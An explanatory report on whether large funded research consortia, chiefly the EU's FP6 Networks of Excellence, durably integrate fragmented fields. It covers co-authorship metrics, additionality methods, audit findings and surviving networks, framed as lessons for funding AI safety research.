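# Do large funded research networks integrate a fragmented field? The evidence and its lessons for AI safety research

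## What would it mean for a funded network to integrate a field, and how can it be measured?

Research funders often give a single grant to a consortium, a group of institutions that hold the grant jointly and divide the money and the work among themselves. They do this partly in the hope of integrating a fragmented field. A field is fragmented when groups working on related problems seldom work together, use each other's results or coordinate their plans. Integration is the reduction of fragmentation, and it is durable if it continues after the grant ends. It is hard to tell from a list of joint papers whether consortium grants cause integration, since some of the partners would have worked together anyway.

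The European Union has made integration a policy goal in its own right. The European Commission (2001) said the purpose of the European Research Area, its plan for joining up national research systems, was to "decompartmentalise" research in Europe. It proposed several new instruments for this, including the Network of Excellence, a type of grant meant to achieve lasting integration of its partner institutions' research.

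The funder's problem is easiest to see in a small field, such as European research in the early 2000s on how governments support science and innovation. Philippe Larédo coordinated an EU project to prepare a network for these researchers. In its final report, the European Commission's *Thematic Network on Policies for Research and Innovation in the Move Towards the Era* (2007), he estimated that there were fewer than 500 of them in the fifteen member states of the time, or perhaps fewer than 1,000 on the broadest definition. They came from economics, sociology, political science and management. He wrote that each country, and more and more regions, wanted its own specialised team, so the researchers were spread across many small groups, few of them big enough to offer good doctoral training. National statistics on science were also not reliably comparable.

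Such groups have little reason to solve these problems on their own. A team that spends a year reconciling the statistics of fifteen countries does all the work, while the whole field benefits. National funders face much the same problem. A consortium grant looks like a remedy because it pays for the travel, the coordinator and the tedious shared work that no single group would fund, and because groups have to talk to each other to apply. This does not mean the field should become one organisation. Larédo thought it dangerous to jump to a single institute, and wanted to keep the teams competing and spread across Europe while they learned to cooperate. Some of the scatter was useful because governments had wanted experts close at hand.

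### Four degrees of integration

PRIME (Policies for Research and Innovation in the Move towards the European Research Area) was the network that grew out of Larédo's project. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded projects, it included over 200 researchers and 150 doctoral students from more than 40 institutions in 16 countries. Together, PRIME and the project before it provide an example of each of the four degrees of integration between groups.

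The lowest degree of integration is contact, in which members of different groups meet and learn what the others are doing, as more than 50 researchers did at a workshop on public-sector research in Pisa in July 2003. A higher degree is joint work, in which people from different groups carry out research together. Larédo, from a laboratory near Paris, and Andrea Bonaccorsi, from Pisa, led the team that turned the workshop's subject into a written research programme.

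Groups share resources when they rely on the same data, equipment or courses. The Università della Svizzera italiana's *ENIP* describes a PRIME project in which producers of science statistics from different countries set out to make their data comparable. Integration is highest when groups decide together what to study. PRIME's founders drew up a common agenda of 19 themes and over 60 topics, but an agenda that long does little to limit what each group studies. A stronger example would be a group that closes a line of work because a partner does it better.

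Luukkonen, Nedeva and Barré (2006) argued in *Understanding the dynamics of networks of excellence* that integration has several dimensions, which call for different measures. On this view, it is too simple to treat the four degrees as a single scale that a network moves up. They took PRIME as their case and asked how anyone could monitor a network of this type. They also critically examined the assumptions behind the grants, particularly about how integration relates to excellence. They acknowledged that their reliance on PRIME limited the analysis.

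PRIME's first months suggest that a network need not complete one degree of integration before starting the next. The Commission's formula, as described in *A Theory of Meta-Organisation* (Bor 2014), allowed a network up to €1 million a year for every 50 researchers, or €20,000 each. Larédo estimated that this was about a fifth of the cost of a full-time researcher. PRIME asked for less and received about 5 per cent of that cost per researcher, roughly a quarter of what the formula allowed. Half a year into the grant, he wrote that the money was enough for meetings, exchanges and reviews but not for research. The network thus had contact, an agreed agenda and plans for shared statistics, while joint research, which should come earlier if the degrees form a ladder, was short of funds. Larédo had an interest in a larger grant, and six months is early to judge, but his complaint was specific.

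Teams can also write papers together for years without reaching the higher degrees of integration, such as having a say in each other's plans. PRIME's applicants told the Commission that their field remained fragmented even though they had already collaborated in earlier EU programmes. They had done joint work without acquiring common databases or a lasting structure.

Bor quotes the Commission's list of things for assessors to examine, which covers all four degrees: regular "co-programming" of the partners' activities, building up strengths and reducing weaknesses, common equipment and platforms, regular joint projects, joint training, staff exchanges, and electronic communication. The list gives no weights, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a network that did well on half of it and badly on the rest had integrated anything. Bor expected the networks to favour joint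 projects and common research tools over shared personnel policies, because the grants depended on the number of researchers and might involve their employers only weakly. She also saw a risk that applicants would list researchers who had little interest in taking part.

That last point matters for measurement because a member on paper may not take part in practice. Similarly, a network may build a shared database that nobody uses. According to CORDIS's *Commission publishes performance indicators for Networks of Excellence*, the Commission told networks that setting up a common tool was indispensable but did not by itself demonstrate durable integration. Growing use of the tool by all the partners would count as progress.

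Researchers can integrate without their organisations doing so. Two universities whose professors publish together may go on hiring, teaching and buying equipment exactly as before. In a later article, *Towards understanding integration in research and research policy*, Luukkonen and Nedeva (2010) offered a framework covering both researchers and organisations, again with a Network of Excellence as the example. In *Measuring the integration and coordination dynamics of the European Research Area*, Barré, Henriques and colleagues studied integration at the scale of countries. They distinguished research that is integrated at European level, research that countries coordinate, and research that merely goes on side by side. They applied this distinction separately to setting directions, funding research and carrying it out, so countries might score high on one and low on another.

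### Measuring ties

Most quantitative studies of integration use publications, which carry names, addresses and dates. An analyst uses these to build a co-authorship network, a graph in which researchers are points and a line, called a tie, joins any two who have published together. The points can also be research groups or institutions. The studies rely heavily on three measures taken from such graphs.

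Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. If 83 of every 100 ties in a field join two people from the same discipline, homophily by discipline is 83 per cent. The number means little until it is set against chance. Suppose that researchers chose partners with no regard to discipline. The probability that one end of a tie falls in a discipline with share p of the researchers is p, and the probability that both ends do is p × p. Adding up over all the disciplines gives the baseline:

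expected homophily = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The baseline is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50 per cent, when two disciplines are of equal size. It is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 per cent, when one discipline has 90 per cent of the researchers and the other has 10 per cent. An observed figure of 83 per cent indicates strong separation in the evenly split field but next to none in the lopsided one. An analyst can compare fields of different make-up by dividing the excess over the baseline by the largest possible excess. The evenly split field scores 0.33/0.50, or 66 per cent, and the lopsided one scores 0.01/0.18, or about 6 per cent.

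The formula gives a slightly high value for small fields because nobody can be their own co-author. It also assumes that members of every group have about the same number of ties. They often don't, since a discipline that publishes in large teams accounts for more ties than its headcount suggests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used simulations to address this. One test kept the network fixed and shuffled the group labels among the authors. Another kept each author's number of ties and rewired the partners at random. They ran each test 1,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced as much separation as they had observed.

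Average path length measures how far apart people are. The path length between two researchers is the smallest number of ties connecting them. It is 1 for co-authors and 2 for people who have not written together but share a co-author. Roytburg and Miller compared the average path length between members of different groups with the average within groups. A longer average path between groups indicates separation. They also computed a version in which repeated collaboration shortens the distance.

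A single new collaboration can change path lengths a lot while barely changing homophily. In an invented example, each researcher in two groups of ten has published with everyone in their own group and nobody outside it. Then a researcher from one group writes a paper with a researcher from the other. Everyone can now reach everyone else in at most three steps, where before no path connected the groups. Homophily falls only from 100 per cent to 98.9 per cent, because 90 of the 91 ties are still internal. The average path length over all connected pairs rises from 1 to about 1.9, because the average previously left out pairs with no path between them. A rising average can therefore mean that a field is joining up. A short path can also depend on a single broker, a researcher through whom many connections between two communities pass, and disappear when that person changes jobs.

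Persistence is the share of ties created under a grant that remain active after it ends. Of the three measures, it is the closest to what a funder of durable integration wants to know, but it depends heavily on what counts as active. *Research Funding and Collaboration* (Davies, Gush and colleagues, 2021), a study of New Zealand researchers, counts a tie as active for ten years after the pair's latest joint paper. That is sensible for describing a network but would not work for measuring persistence, because a single paper in the last year of a grant would keep the tie active for a decade. A stricter count requires a new joint paper after the grant, preferably after a gap of two or three years, because papers from the funded work continue to appear long after the grant ends.

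Starting a collaboration and maintaining one may also have different causes. *Collaboration dynamics among institutions in the European research space*, by Kronegger, Mali and colleagues, therefore examines separately which factors help institutions form ties in the EU's research programmes and which help them maintain those ties. A grant could help institutions start collaborating without helping them continue.

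Co-authorship doesn't show much of what integrates a field. A group that uses another's dataset may only cite it. Someone who reads a draft and saves its writer six months of wasted effort gets at most a line in the acknowledgements. A doctoral student who moves to another laboratory brings methods and habits along, but may never publish with the old supervisor again. Even if everyone in the field had used ENIP's comparable statistics, this would have added almost nothing to a co-authorship network. Co-authorship can also overstate integration, when partners put each other's names on papers to which they contributed little.

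Analysts can fill part of the gap with surveys and with records of data downloads, staff exchanges and joint funding applications. ERA-LEARN's *Examples of indicators at project level*, which offers suggestions for evaluating European research projects, lists co-authorships and new joint proposals as quantities to count, and changes to organisations' research programmes as something to describe qualitatively. Those changes are the closest to joint decisions on what to study, but they are also the hardest to count. Toivanen and Suominen (2014), in *Epistemic integration of the European Research Area*, instead examined where Finnish research drew its knowledge from between 1995 and 2010. They recommended that policymakers clarify what the European Research Area is meant to achieve for knowledge, and rethink the strategy of "reducing fragmentation" altogether.

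### What would have happened anyway

A funder that counts joint papers before and after a grant will nearly always find more of them after, but the comparison doesn't show how many resulted from the grant. The part that matters is called additionality, meaning what would not have happened without the funding.

Part of the increase probably comes from a selection effect, meaning that funded and unfunded groups already differed before the funding. Reviewers favour consortia whose members are productive, well connected and already moving closer together. Another part comes from the growth of co-authorship across science, because of which almost any set of researchers will co-author more in later years. A third part comes from the grant's reporting requirements. If a consortium has to show its funder joint output every year, its members will produce joint papers, and some of those pairs will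 have no reason to keep collaborating once the reporting stops.

All three raise the count during the grant. Only the papers written for the funder can be expected to decline once it ends, so waiting a few years removes that source of error but not the other two. Removing those requires a comparison with people who did not get the grant.

One method compares applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Most funders rank proposals and draw a line where the budget runs out. Proposals just above and just below the line are usually of similar quality, and which side they fall on is largely luck, because reviewers' scores are imprecise. If the winners later collaborate more than the near-misses, the grant is the likely reason. The method has limits for consortia. A programme that funds twenty networks has only a handful near the line. Rejected groups may find money elsewhere,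 which makes the grant's effect look smaller than it was. The result also applies only to borderline proposals, which may not resemble the best ones.

Applying for a grant together already brings researchers into contact. Larédo's preparatory project drew more than 130 people into its meetings and working groups before PRIME's grant began, and those people would still have known each other if the Commission had rejected PRIME. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed funding therefore measures what the award added, but not the effects of applying that both groups share.

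Davies and colleagues estimated the two separately, using a model of pairs of researchers. They combined publication records with 18,811 first-round proposals made from 2000 to 2018 to the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's premier funder of basic research. About one proposal in ten won funding. For each pair in each year, the model estimates the odds that the two published together from whether, in the previous ten years, they had applied together, reached the second round together or won together. It controls for their citations, how many co-authors each had before, the overlap between their fields and the general trend from year to year. It also compares each pair with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any fixed reason why the two suit each other.

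Without those controls, winning together was associated with about 88 per cent higher odds of co-authorship, on top of the effects of applying and of reaching the second round. With the controls, the figure one year ahead fell to 9 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the raw association had come from differences between pairs and years. But papers take time to produce, and the effect of winning was 65 per cent at a lag of three years and 89 per cent at four. Applying together doubled the odds after one year but had no detectable effect by the third.

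Davies and colleagues concluded that funding does appear to cause later co-authorship, though they could not say whether the money or the prestige of winning was responsible. Some doubt remains about causation, because comparing a pair of researchers with itself over time controls only for what stays the same about them. If two researchers had a very good idea one year, that idea could explain both the grant they won and the papers they wrote together.

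Random assignment removes that doubt. If a funder draws lots among acceptable proposals, winners and losers differ only by chance, including in their ideas. But a large consortium counts as a single draw however many researchers it contains, so an experiment would need dozens of consortia, and few funders would let a lottery decide that many. Workshop seats and small travel grants are easier to assign at random, so experiments tend to study cheap, brief contact. As a result, there is firm evidence about the lower degrees of integration, but evidence about the higher ones has to come from weaker methods.

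### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A funder gives a five-year grant to a consortium of forty research groups, which form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs. Of these pairs, 60 publish together before the grant, 150 during it, and 100 in the years after it. A second consortium of forty groups narrowly fails to get the same grant. Over the same three periods, it has 60, 85 and then 90 pairs that publish together.

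| Pairs publishing together (invented figures) | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded consortium | 60 | 150 | 100 |
| Rejected consortium | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| Change since before, funded | – | +90 | +40 |
| Change since before, rejected | – | +25 | +30 |
| Gain over the comparison | – | 65 | 10 |

The funder's final report would probably give the lasting gain as 40 pairs, a rise of two-thirds. But the rejected consortium gained 30 pairs without a grant, so the lasting gain over the comparison is 10 pairs, and the report's figure is four times too high. During the grant, the gain over the comparison was 65 pairs, so about 85 per cent of what the grant added was lost after it ended.

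This calculation assumes that the two consortia would have gained the same number of pairs without the money. If the funded groups were already converging faster and would have gained 35 pairs unaided instead of 30, the lasting effect falls to 5. If the rejected groups gained 10 of their pairs through a smaller grant from another funder, it rises to 20. A difference of 10 pairs between two consortia could also be due to chance, so a serious evaluation needs many consortia.

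The table also doesn't give enough information to calculate persistence. Suppose that all 60 original pairs kept publishing throughout and that no new pairs formed after the grant. Then 90 pairs were new during the grant and 40 of those survived, so persistence is 44 per cent. If instead only 30 of the original pairs were still active at the end, 70 of the 90 new ones must have survived, which is 78 per cent. The totals are the same in both cases. In the second, the grant replaced old partnerships with new ones, which might be what the funder wanted or might be mere turnover. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to follow each pair by name.

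AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which is making systems pursue what people intend, as well as constraining harmful behaviour and finding out what goes on inside a model. Its funders have the same problem as the funders of European innovation studies, which is that groups with different training and institutional homes work on neighbouring questions, often with little contact. Roytburg and Miller measured one such separation, between AI safety and AI ethics research. They point out that safety researchers who study the inner workings of models and ethics researchers who press for transparency are both trying to make opaque systems intelligible. A funder could pay such groups to meet, share tools or plan their research together. It would then have to work out which new collaborations it had caused, because newcomers to the field form ties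 every year without its help.

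## What were Europe's Networks of Excellence meant to do, and did they do it?

The European Union funded 167 Networks of Excellence under its Sixth Framework Programme (FP6), which ran from 2002 to 2006. The stated purpose of the grants was lasting integration, so the networks are a direct test of whether funding can achieve it. Four groups of evaluators reported on them between 2004 and 2009. The partners generally worked well together while they were funded, but few of the networks seem to have become able to continue without the grants. The Commission thought this verdict too pessimistic, and many of the networks said they had needed more time.

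### A grant for integration

In January 2000, the Commission set out its plan for a European Research Area, a unified area for research comparable to the common market for goods and services. *Evaluation of the Sixth Framework Programmes for Research and Technological Development 2002-2006* (Rietschel, Arnold et al., 2009) traces the plan to worries that Europe lagged behind the United States and Japan in industrial competitiveness and in putting research to use, and that it had no common research policy.

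The framework programmes supplied only 4 to 5 per cent of public research funding in the Union, according to the European Court of Auditors' *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy* (2009). A grant could therefore reshape European research only if it changed how institutions used the rest of their budgets.

FP6 introduced the Networks of Excellence alongside another new type of large grant, the Integrated Project, which paid a consortium to reach particular scientific or technological goals.

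Each network had a joint programme of activities. To integrate their work directly, the partners exchanged doctoral students and staff, visited each other's facilities, and set up "virtual" laboratories and institutes. They also did joint research, often through internal calls, in which members proposed projects and the network paid for some of them out of its EU grant. An internal call gives a network some of a funder's power over what its members study, but only to the extent that the grant can pay for the work. Other activities, such as summer schools and visits to companies, spread the results to outsiders.

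*University networks look for longer life* (Mundell, 2007) reported that the networks were meant to become financially independent after four or five years of EU funding. In effect, the grant would pay for the partners to join up, and by the time it ended they would value the arrangement enough to fund it themselves or find another funder.

The European Court of Auditors put the total EU contribution to the 167 networks at €1.2 billion. The networks had about 5,000 participants, which were partner institutions, not individual researchers. The average network had around 30 partners and a €7 million grant. Integrated Projects were a much bigger programme, with almost 700 grants worth €6.5 billion in total.

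A network could have had far fewer than thirty partners, since the Commission's guidance asked for at least six. According to Rietschel and colleagues, the concept changed several times. At one point the Commission had in mind a few partners sharing tens of millions of euros, but its later publicity increasingly called for many participants. Size matters for integration because six institutions form 15 pairs and thirty form 435. The networks were also mostly academic, and industry had only 7.6 per cent of the places and 4 per cent of the money.

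### An early warning

The European Parliament and the Council asked for an independent evaluation of the new grants when they adopted FP6. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the New Instruments of Framework Programme VI* (Marimon, 2004) reports the conclusions of the nine experts who carried it out. They used the Commission's statistics on the first grants, 275 completed questionnaires, and hearings with applicants in Rome, Prague and Munich. Most of the questionnaires came from people who had led an application, slightly under half of them successfully, and covered Integrated Projects as well as networks. The funded research was only just starting in mid-2004, so the experts could judge the design of the grants but not their effects.

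The panel estimated that the average network partner would receive about €45,000 a year, compared with €75,000 in an Integrated Project. It had to guess how long the grants would last, but the Court's later averages of €7 million, 30 partners and five years work out to nearly the same amount, about €47,000 per partner a year. Philippe Larédo's figures for PRIME, the network of innovation researchers, imply that a full-time researcher cost roughly €100,000 a year, so the average partner's share would have paid for less than half of one researcher. The amounts varied widely by field. Partners in food research networks, which had about 20 members, could expect about €145,000 a year, while those in information technology networks, which averaged 36 members, could expect under €40,000.

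Of the applicants who answered the Marimon panel's questionnaire, 61 per cent agreed that the application process created artificially large partnerships. This figure covers both types of grant. Rejected applicants agreed more strongly than successful ones, so disappointment may explain part of this result. The panel thought that the Commission had caused the problem by calling for "critical mass" without properly defining it. Applicants took this to mean that a bigger consortium had a better chance.

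The panel's main criticism of the networks concerned the concept of "durable integration" itself. Many applicants and some of the Commission's own staff had misunderstood it. In many sectors, institutions saw each other as competitors and would cooperate on a particular project but not integrate. The hearings showed that partners could rarely promise anything beyond the length of the contract. The panel still wanted to keep the networks, but recommended that the grant also cover looser collaboration and smaller groups, including clusters of only a few institutions.

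Coordinators of the funded networks were more hopeful. Of the 36 who replied, only one was unsure whether the network would continue. But although the EU money had barely begun to arrive, 42 per cent already expected their network to continue and look for additional funding after the grant ended.

The Commission responded with a guidance note on how to measure progress. According to CORDIS, the Commission asked networks for verifiable indicators, such as the number of staff exchanged each year and how far partners had aligned their training programmes. These would show whether partners were integrating during the grant, but not who would pay for the exchanges and training afterwards.

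### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined both types of grant in a report adopted in June 2009. Its staff visited 14 projects, eight of which were networks, and spoke to 36 coordinators and participants. They also surveyed 387 organisations, held round tables with 60 researchers, and analysed 399 reviews that independent experts had carried out before the end of 2007. Of these, 101 concerned networks.

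In the survey, all the network coordinators and 94 per cent of the other participants were satisfied with the networking, and nearly as many of the participants were satisfied with the quality of the collaboration. Private companies were less enthusiastic than universities and public research centres. The expert reviewers also judged collaboration effective in at least two-thirds of the networks. The findings on integration were more mixed, and the finding on whether it would last was wholly negative.

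| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Court's survey | Satisfaction with networking | 100% of coordinators, 94% of participants |
| Expert reviews of 101 networks | Full restructuring of activities and integration between partners | 59 networks |
| Court's visits to eight networks | Self-sustaining research and partnerships | None |
| Expert group of 2008, as the Court reports it | Convincing progress towards self-sustaining integration | A minority of networks |

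The reviewers and the auditors were probably judging different things. The reviewers found that 59 of 101 networks had fully integrated, while the auditors found that none of the eight they visited could sustain itself. If 58 per cent of all the networks had been self-sustaining, the chance of picking eight at random and finding none would have been 0.42⁸, or about one in a thousand. The Court does not describe its eight networks as a random sample, but the gap is too wide for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

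The reviewers assessed progress during the grant, using the Commission's form, to help it decide whether a project should continue. A network could use EU money to reorganise its members' joint work thoroughly and still find nobody willing to pay for that work later. The European Court of Auditors described one information technology network that had done much of what the Commission wanted. Its members shared knowledge, built a web portal covering research in their field, and set up a school. They then applied for and received a second phase of EU funding. The participants told the auditors that they could not maintain the integrating activities once the funding stopped.

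The reviews were also rather lenient, as the experts found only six of the 399 projects unsatisfactory. The Court concluded that the Commission's departments had not made the reviews consistent enough to indicate performance. The figure of 59 networks is therefore best read as a rough count of those that had so far done what they promised.

The audit found no self-sustaining networks in its sample of eight, but there may have been some among the rest. If 20 per cent of all the networks had been self-sustaining, a random sample of eight would have missed every one of them about 17 per cent of the time, and at 30 per cent, about 6 per cent of the time. The audit is therefore compatible with what an expert group concluded after studying the networks for the Commission in 2008. According to the European Court of Auditors, the group found that only a minority had moved convincingly towards integration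 that could survive the end of EU funding.

The Court also set a demanding standard, since it treated dependence on continued public support as a failure, and much academic research depends on public money indefinitely. A network whose members kept working together on national grants after its own grant ended would not have counted as self-sustaining, even though their integration had lasted. Many networks were also still running during the audit, so the auditors were partly judging whether integration was likely to last. Studies of who published together afterwards can better detect collaboration that continued without a formal network.

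### Why the partners held back

The European Court of Auditors found that most participants had committed a relatively small part of their research capacity to the network. In 12 of the 14 projects it visited, which included both networks and Integrated Projects, it found participants that put in 30 to 80 per cent less of their own resources than the EU reimbursed. It warned that EU money might be replacing money the institutions would otherwise have spent themselves. The Commission replied that reviewers had rated over 80 per cent of projects acceptable or better, which suggested that participants had contributed enough. But a network can do good work with a small part of its members' capacity, so the ratings don't show that participants contributed enough. The funding came to €45,000 a year per partner, which was probably too little to get many universities to reorganise a department.

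The partner organisations also would not let a network's governing bodies decide how to use the resources the partners had committed. Joint decisions on what to study are the highest degree of integration, and the networks fell short most clearly on these. Yet 83 per cent of participants told the Court that they were satisfied with how the network coordinated the planning of their research. These findings are compatible, because a university can easily compare its plans with those of 29 others, but letting a committee of them direct its staff is a much larger concession. Public research centres had institutional structures and budget rules that made integration difficult even when they wanted it, while companies worried about who would own the results.

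In most cases, the leading scientists whom the applicants had expected to involve did not take part as planned. This probably made the problem of control worse, because the people with the authority to commit a laboratory were often missing. Rietschel and colleagues cite a survey in which participants said the networks were less central to their work than the EU's traditional research projects. Participants tended to use the networks more to start lasting relationships and prepare research proposals than to do research.

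Many partners may not have known that the Commission wanted anything more than networking. The Court asked successful applicants whether they had understood the difference between the two new types of grant when they chose between them. Among the networks, 86 per cent of coordinators answered "definitely", but only 53 per cent of other participants did. The Commission replied that a very high percentage had apparently understood the distinction, which is true if we also count the 33 per cent of participants who answered "somewhat". The Court concluded from its survey that people had mainly seen the networks as a tool for networking. If so, this helps to explain the high satisfaction, because the grants worked well for participants who expected them to fund networking.

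The Commission was partly responsible for this. It opened the first calls in December 2002 before it had finished its guidance, and the Court found that Commission departments had given applicants inconsistent information. In the survey that Rietschel and colleagues cite, most participants said they had joined a network because the call for proposals prescribed that type of grant. Some presumably wanted money for research and accepted integration as a condition of getting it.

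Rietschel and colleagues gave the bluntest verdict, concluding that the networks had failed to solve the problem for which the Commission designed them. They also concluded that the Commission's apparent wish to sign up as many participants as possible had reinforced fragmentation, and they blamed the near-absence of private companies. They drew on the Marimon report and the 2008 review, so their verdict is not fully independent of those two. They also reported successes. A materials science network had set up a non-profit company to continue its work, and in information technology, according to an earlier evaluation, the networks and other schemes had built more robust alliances.

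The same evaluation was much more favourable to the ERA-NETs, a smaller FP6 scheme that helped national funding agencies plan research together and issue joint calls for proposals. This fits the Court's explanation, because the members of an ERA-NET controlled research budgets and could pay for the topics they agreed on. Even so, few put money into a truly common fund, and most continued to pay only for researchers from their own country.

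### Would more time have helped?

By 2007 many networks were nearing the end of their grants. CORDIS's *NoEs call for additional EU support to guarantee permanence* summarises an opinion paper from 56 of them, about a third of all the networks, representing more than 13,000 researchers. Most networks had received funding for four or five years. The signatories argued that this was too short to find other funders or to develop products and services that could support the network. They had also run into legal and institutional obstacles when they tried to turn their networks into permanent organisations, and they thought the Commission should have looked into these before it launched the grants.

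The signatories also worried that the Commission was losing interest. The first calls of the next framework programme, FP7, had funded only 17 networks, and no support had been announced for existing ones. The signatories asked the Commission to reaffirm its commitment, review the networks more thoroughly, and link them into a "network of networks". They also asked it to let existing networks compete for transitional funding if they could show real integration and make a convincing case that a few more years would make it last. The Commission answered that independent experts would evaluate the networks first.

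Ingemar Pongratz of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, vice-coordinator of Cascade, explained to Mundell why integration was slow. Cascade was a network of 24 research groups that studied the health effects of chemical residues in food. He said that its channels of communication had settled, and its members knew each other much better, only in the third of its five years. By then, five or six groups at different universities were co-authoring papers, which was unusual in the field. He wanted three to four more years of funding at the existing level, but thought that a network close to producing something commercial might need only one more year.

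The Commission suggested that networks apply for FP7 money for specific projects. The campaigners replied that this would split up their work, which the networks existed to prevent. In 2010 the Commission did offer some help through at least two FP7 topics for earlier networks, listed on CORDIS as *Strengthening the implementation of durable integration in FP6 Networks of Excellence* and *Coordination actions to support FP6 NoEs durable integration*.

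The signatories stood to gain from longer grants, but the European Court of Auditors agreed with part of their case. It concluded that the five-year maximum had proved unrealistic, particularly in fields where integration could only come gradually. The Commission had even shortened some networks' grants during contract negotiations, including those of five of the eight networks the auditors visited.

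In its reply to the audit, the Commission said that several networks had reached self-sustained integration, and that networks in information technology and nanotechnology tended to do better than others. It also said that it might be too early to judge whether the networks had achieved self-sustaining partnerships, yet elsewhere in the reply it said that a large number had achieved lasting integration. As evidence it cited the 59 networks out of 101, which it called "almost two thirds" and the Court had called "less than two thirds". The reviews behind that figure give the claim little support, because they could not show what would happen after the funding ended.

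The evidence shows that most networks did not become self-supporting within the period of their grants. The auditors found no self-supporting network among those they visited, and the 2008 expert group found only a minority on course to become so. The networks also campaigned for more money, which would have made little sense if most had been able to support themselves.

It is still unclear whether longer grants would have worked. Of the eight networks the Court visited, the three whose grants the Commission had not shortened were no more self-sustaining than the other five, and the information technology network remained dependent on EU money even after winning a second phase. But these are very few cases, and the grants may have differed little in length. More time would help partners who were still learning to trust each other, as in Cascade, but it would do little about universities that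 refused to give up control of their staff. To find out which problem mattered more, the Commission would have needed to extend some networks and not others that were equally promising. The competition the 56 networks proposed would not have shown this, because it would have selected the networks most likely to survive anyway.

The evaluations also do not show how much of the collaboration the grants caused. None of them compared the funded networks with the rejected applicants over time. The closest evidence is Marimon's survey, in which 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants expected their partnership to continue in some form, and 52 per cent of all respondents thought it likely that they would have submitted a comparable project to another scheme if the new grants had not existed. These answers cover Integrated Projects as well as networks, and they are only what applicants expected in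 December 2003 and early January 2004. Still, they suggest that some of the joint work the Court praised would have happened without the networks.

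## Which networks outlived their grants, and what kept them going?

At least four organisations that began as FP6 Networks of Excellence, or grew out of them, are still running about twenty years later. They are HiPEAC in computer architecture, IMISCOE in migration studies, Alternet (formerly ALTER-Net) in biodiversity research and EuroMarine in marine science. They have survived through further public grants, membership fees or absorption into a successor body, and most have relied on more than one of these. They still run conferences, summer schools and working groups, but their own budgets seem to pay for little joint research.

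IMISCOE and ALTER-Net had only just set up their successors when the European Court of Auditors reported that none of the eight networks it visited could support itself.

The networks report their own membership figures and count different things. HiPEAC counts over 2,500 individual specialists, while the others count institutions. *EuroMarine Association*, a European Maritime Day profile for a 2025 conference, gives more than 50 organisations and over 15,000 researchers, or roughly 300 per organisation. IMISCOE listed only about 20 full members per institute in 2010, so the EuroMarine figure probably counts everyone its member organisations employ in marine research, whether or not they take part in the network.

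| Network | Start of first grant | Money after the first grant | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPEAC | 2004 | Six more EU grants | Over 2,500 people |
| IMISCOE | 2004 | Members' fees | 75 institutes |
| Alternet | 2004 | Partners' contributions and Norwegian public money | 33 institutes |
| EuroMarine | Merger of three FP6 networks, launched in 2014 | An EU grant to plan the merger, then members' fees | More than 50 organisations |
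| PASCAL | 2003 | One more EU grant, until 2013 | 15 partners in the last grant |
| ReSIST | 2006 | None known | Ended in 2009 |

### Living on public grants

HiPEAC began by giving seed money to European research teams that wanted to collaborate, according to CORDIS's *HiPEAC celebrates 10 years of achievement*. It also started a conference, a summer school and a series of "vision" documents about the future of computing systems. The European Commission funded it as a Network of Excellence three times. When the EU stopped offering that type of grant, HiPEAC switched to grants called support actions, which pay for coordination but not research.

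HiPEAC's work changed along with its funding. According to CORDIS, one of its earlier grants included a programme to coordinate joint research between members. HiPEAC is now on its seventh grant and concentrates on networking and roadmapping (drawing up a shared view of where the technology should go). Roadmapping comes close to a joint decision on what to study, because it gives members some influence over what the EU funds, but no member has to follow the roadmap.

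HiPEAC would fail the Court's test because it has depended on EU money for over twenty years. Its membership grew from 1,500 to over 2,500 in the second decade of that funding, but this doesn't show whether members would pay for the network themselves.

PASCAL, a machine learning network, took the same route but stopped sooner. LRI's *PASCAL2*, a page from one of the partner laboratories, attributes the second grant to the success of the first. Yet the number of partners fell from 56 to 15. The second grant ended in February 2013, and PASCAL does not appear to have continued afterwards. ELLIS (2020), which describes a European machine learning network proposed in 2018, argues that the field still faced barriers a new network should tackle.

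Belgium renewed its support for much longer. Its Interuniversity Attraction Poles programme, which began in 1987, funded networks of research teams from the country's different language communities in five-year phases. According to Belspo's *The Interuniversity Attraction Poles (PAI) Programme*, the last phase, from 2012 to 2017, supported 47 networks with 369 teams, 112 of them foreign. It paid for the equivalent of about 500 full-time researchers, which is 1.4 per team, or nearly 2 if they all worked in the Belgian teams. The average partner in an FP6 network received enough for less than half a researcher. Belgian teams therefore had more money for joint research, and they also had fewer partners to coordinate with, because a network had about eight teams, compared with around thirty partners in an FP6 network.

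Even this programme ended after a reform of the Belgian state moved responsibility for it from the federal government to the language communities, whose governments replaced it with a scheme called EOS. *EOS infosession* (Goolaerts and Verbaeys, 2016) summarised the new terms as "Project funding instead of network funding". Each grant would last four years instead of five and support three to six main research groups, including at least one from each of the two main language communities. Each group would receive at least €120,000 a year. The governments still funded joint research generously, but they no longer paid for a network as such.

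The Flemish research funder has since decided not to launch any more EOS calls either. FWO's *EOS Research project* directs researchers who want to work across the language border to Weave, a scheme within its ordinary project funding. The Belgian networks depended on public support for thirty years and lost it when a different level of government took control of the budget, so their ending is weak evidence about how well they had worked.

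### Getting the members to pay

IMISCOE came closest to what the Commission had intended. It started with 19 research institutes and received €4.6 million from the EU. In autumn 2008, with its grant due to end the following March, all 23 institutes then in the network signed letters of intent to continue. A successor funded by fees started in April 2009. The Commission allowed the old network to spend its leftover money until March 2010, so the two overlapped for a year. This arrangement resembled the transitional support that 56 networks had asked for in 2007, and it cost the EU almost nothing extra.

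Spending that year also suggests what the members were willing to pay for. The old network was short of money, so it cancelled the travel grants that had let 99 doctoral students visit partner institutes. It could not afford its conference for doctoral students either, but the successor's board considered the conference important enough to fund one in Lisbon in February 2010. The successor kept the members in contact but gave up some of the common structure that the EU grant had supported. It stopped organising all its research in nine fixed clusters and invited members to propose their own initiatives.

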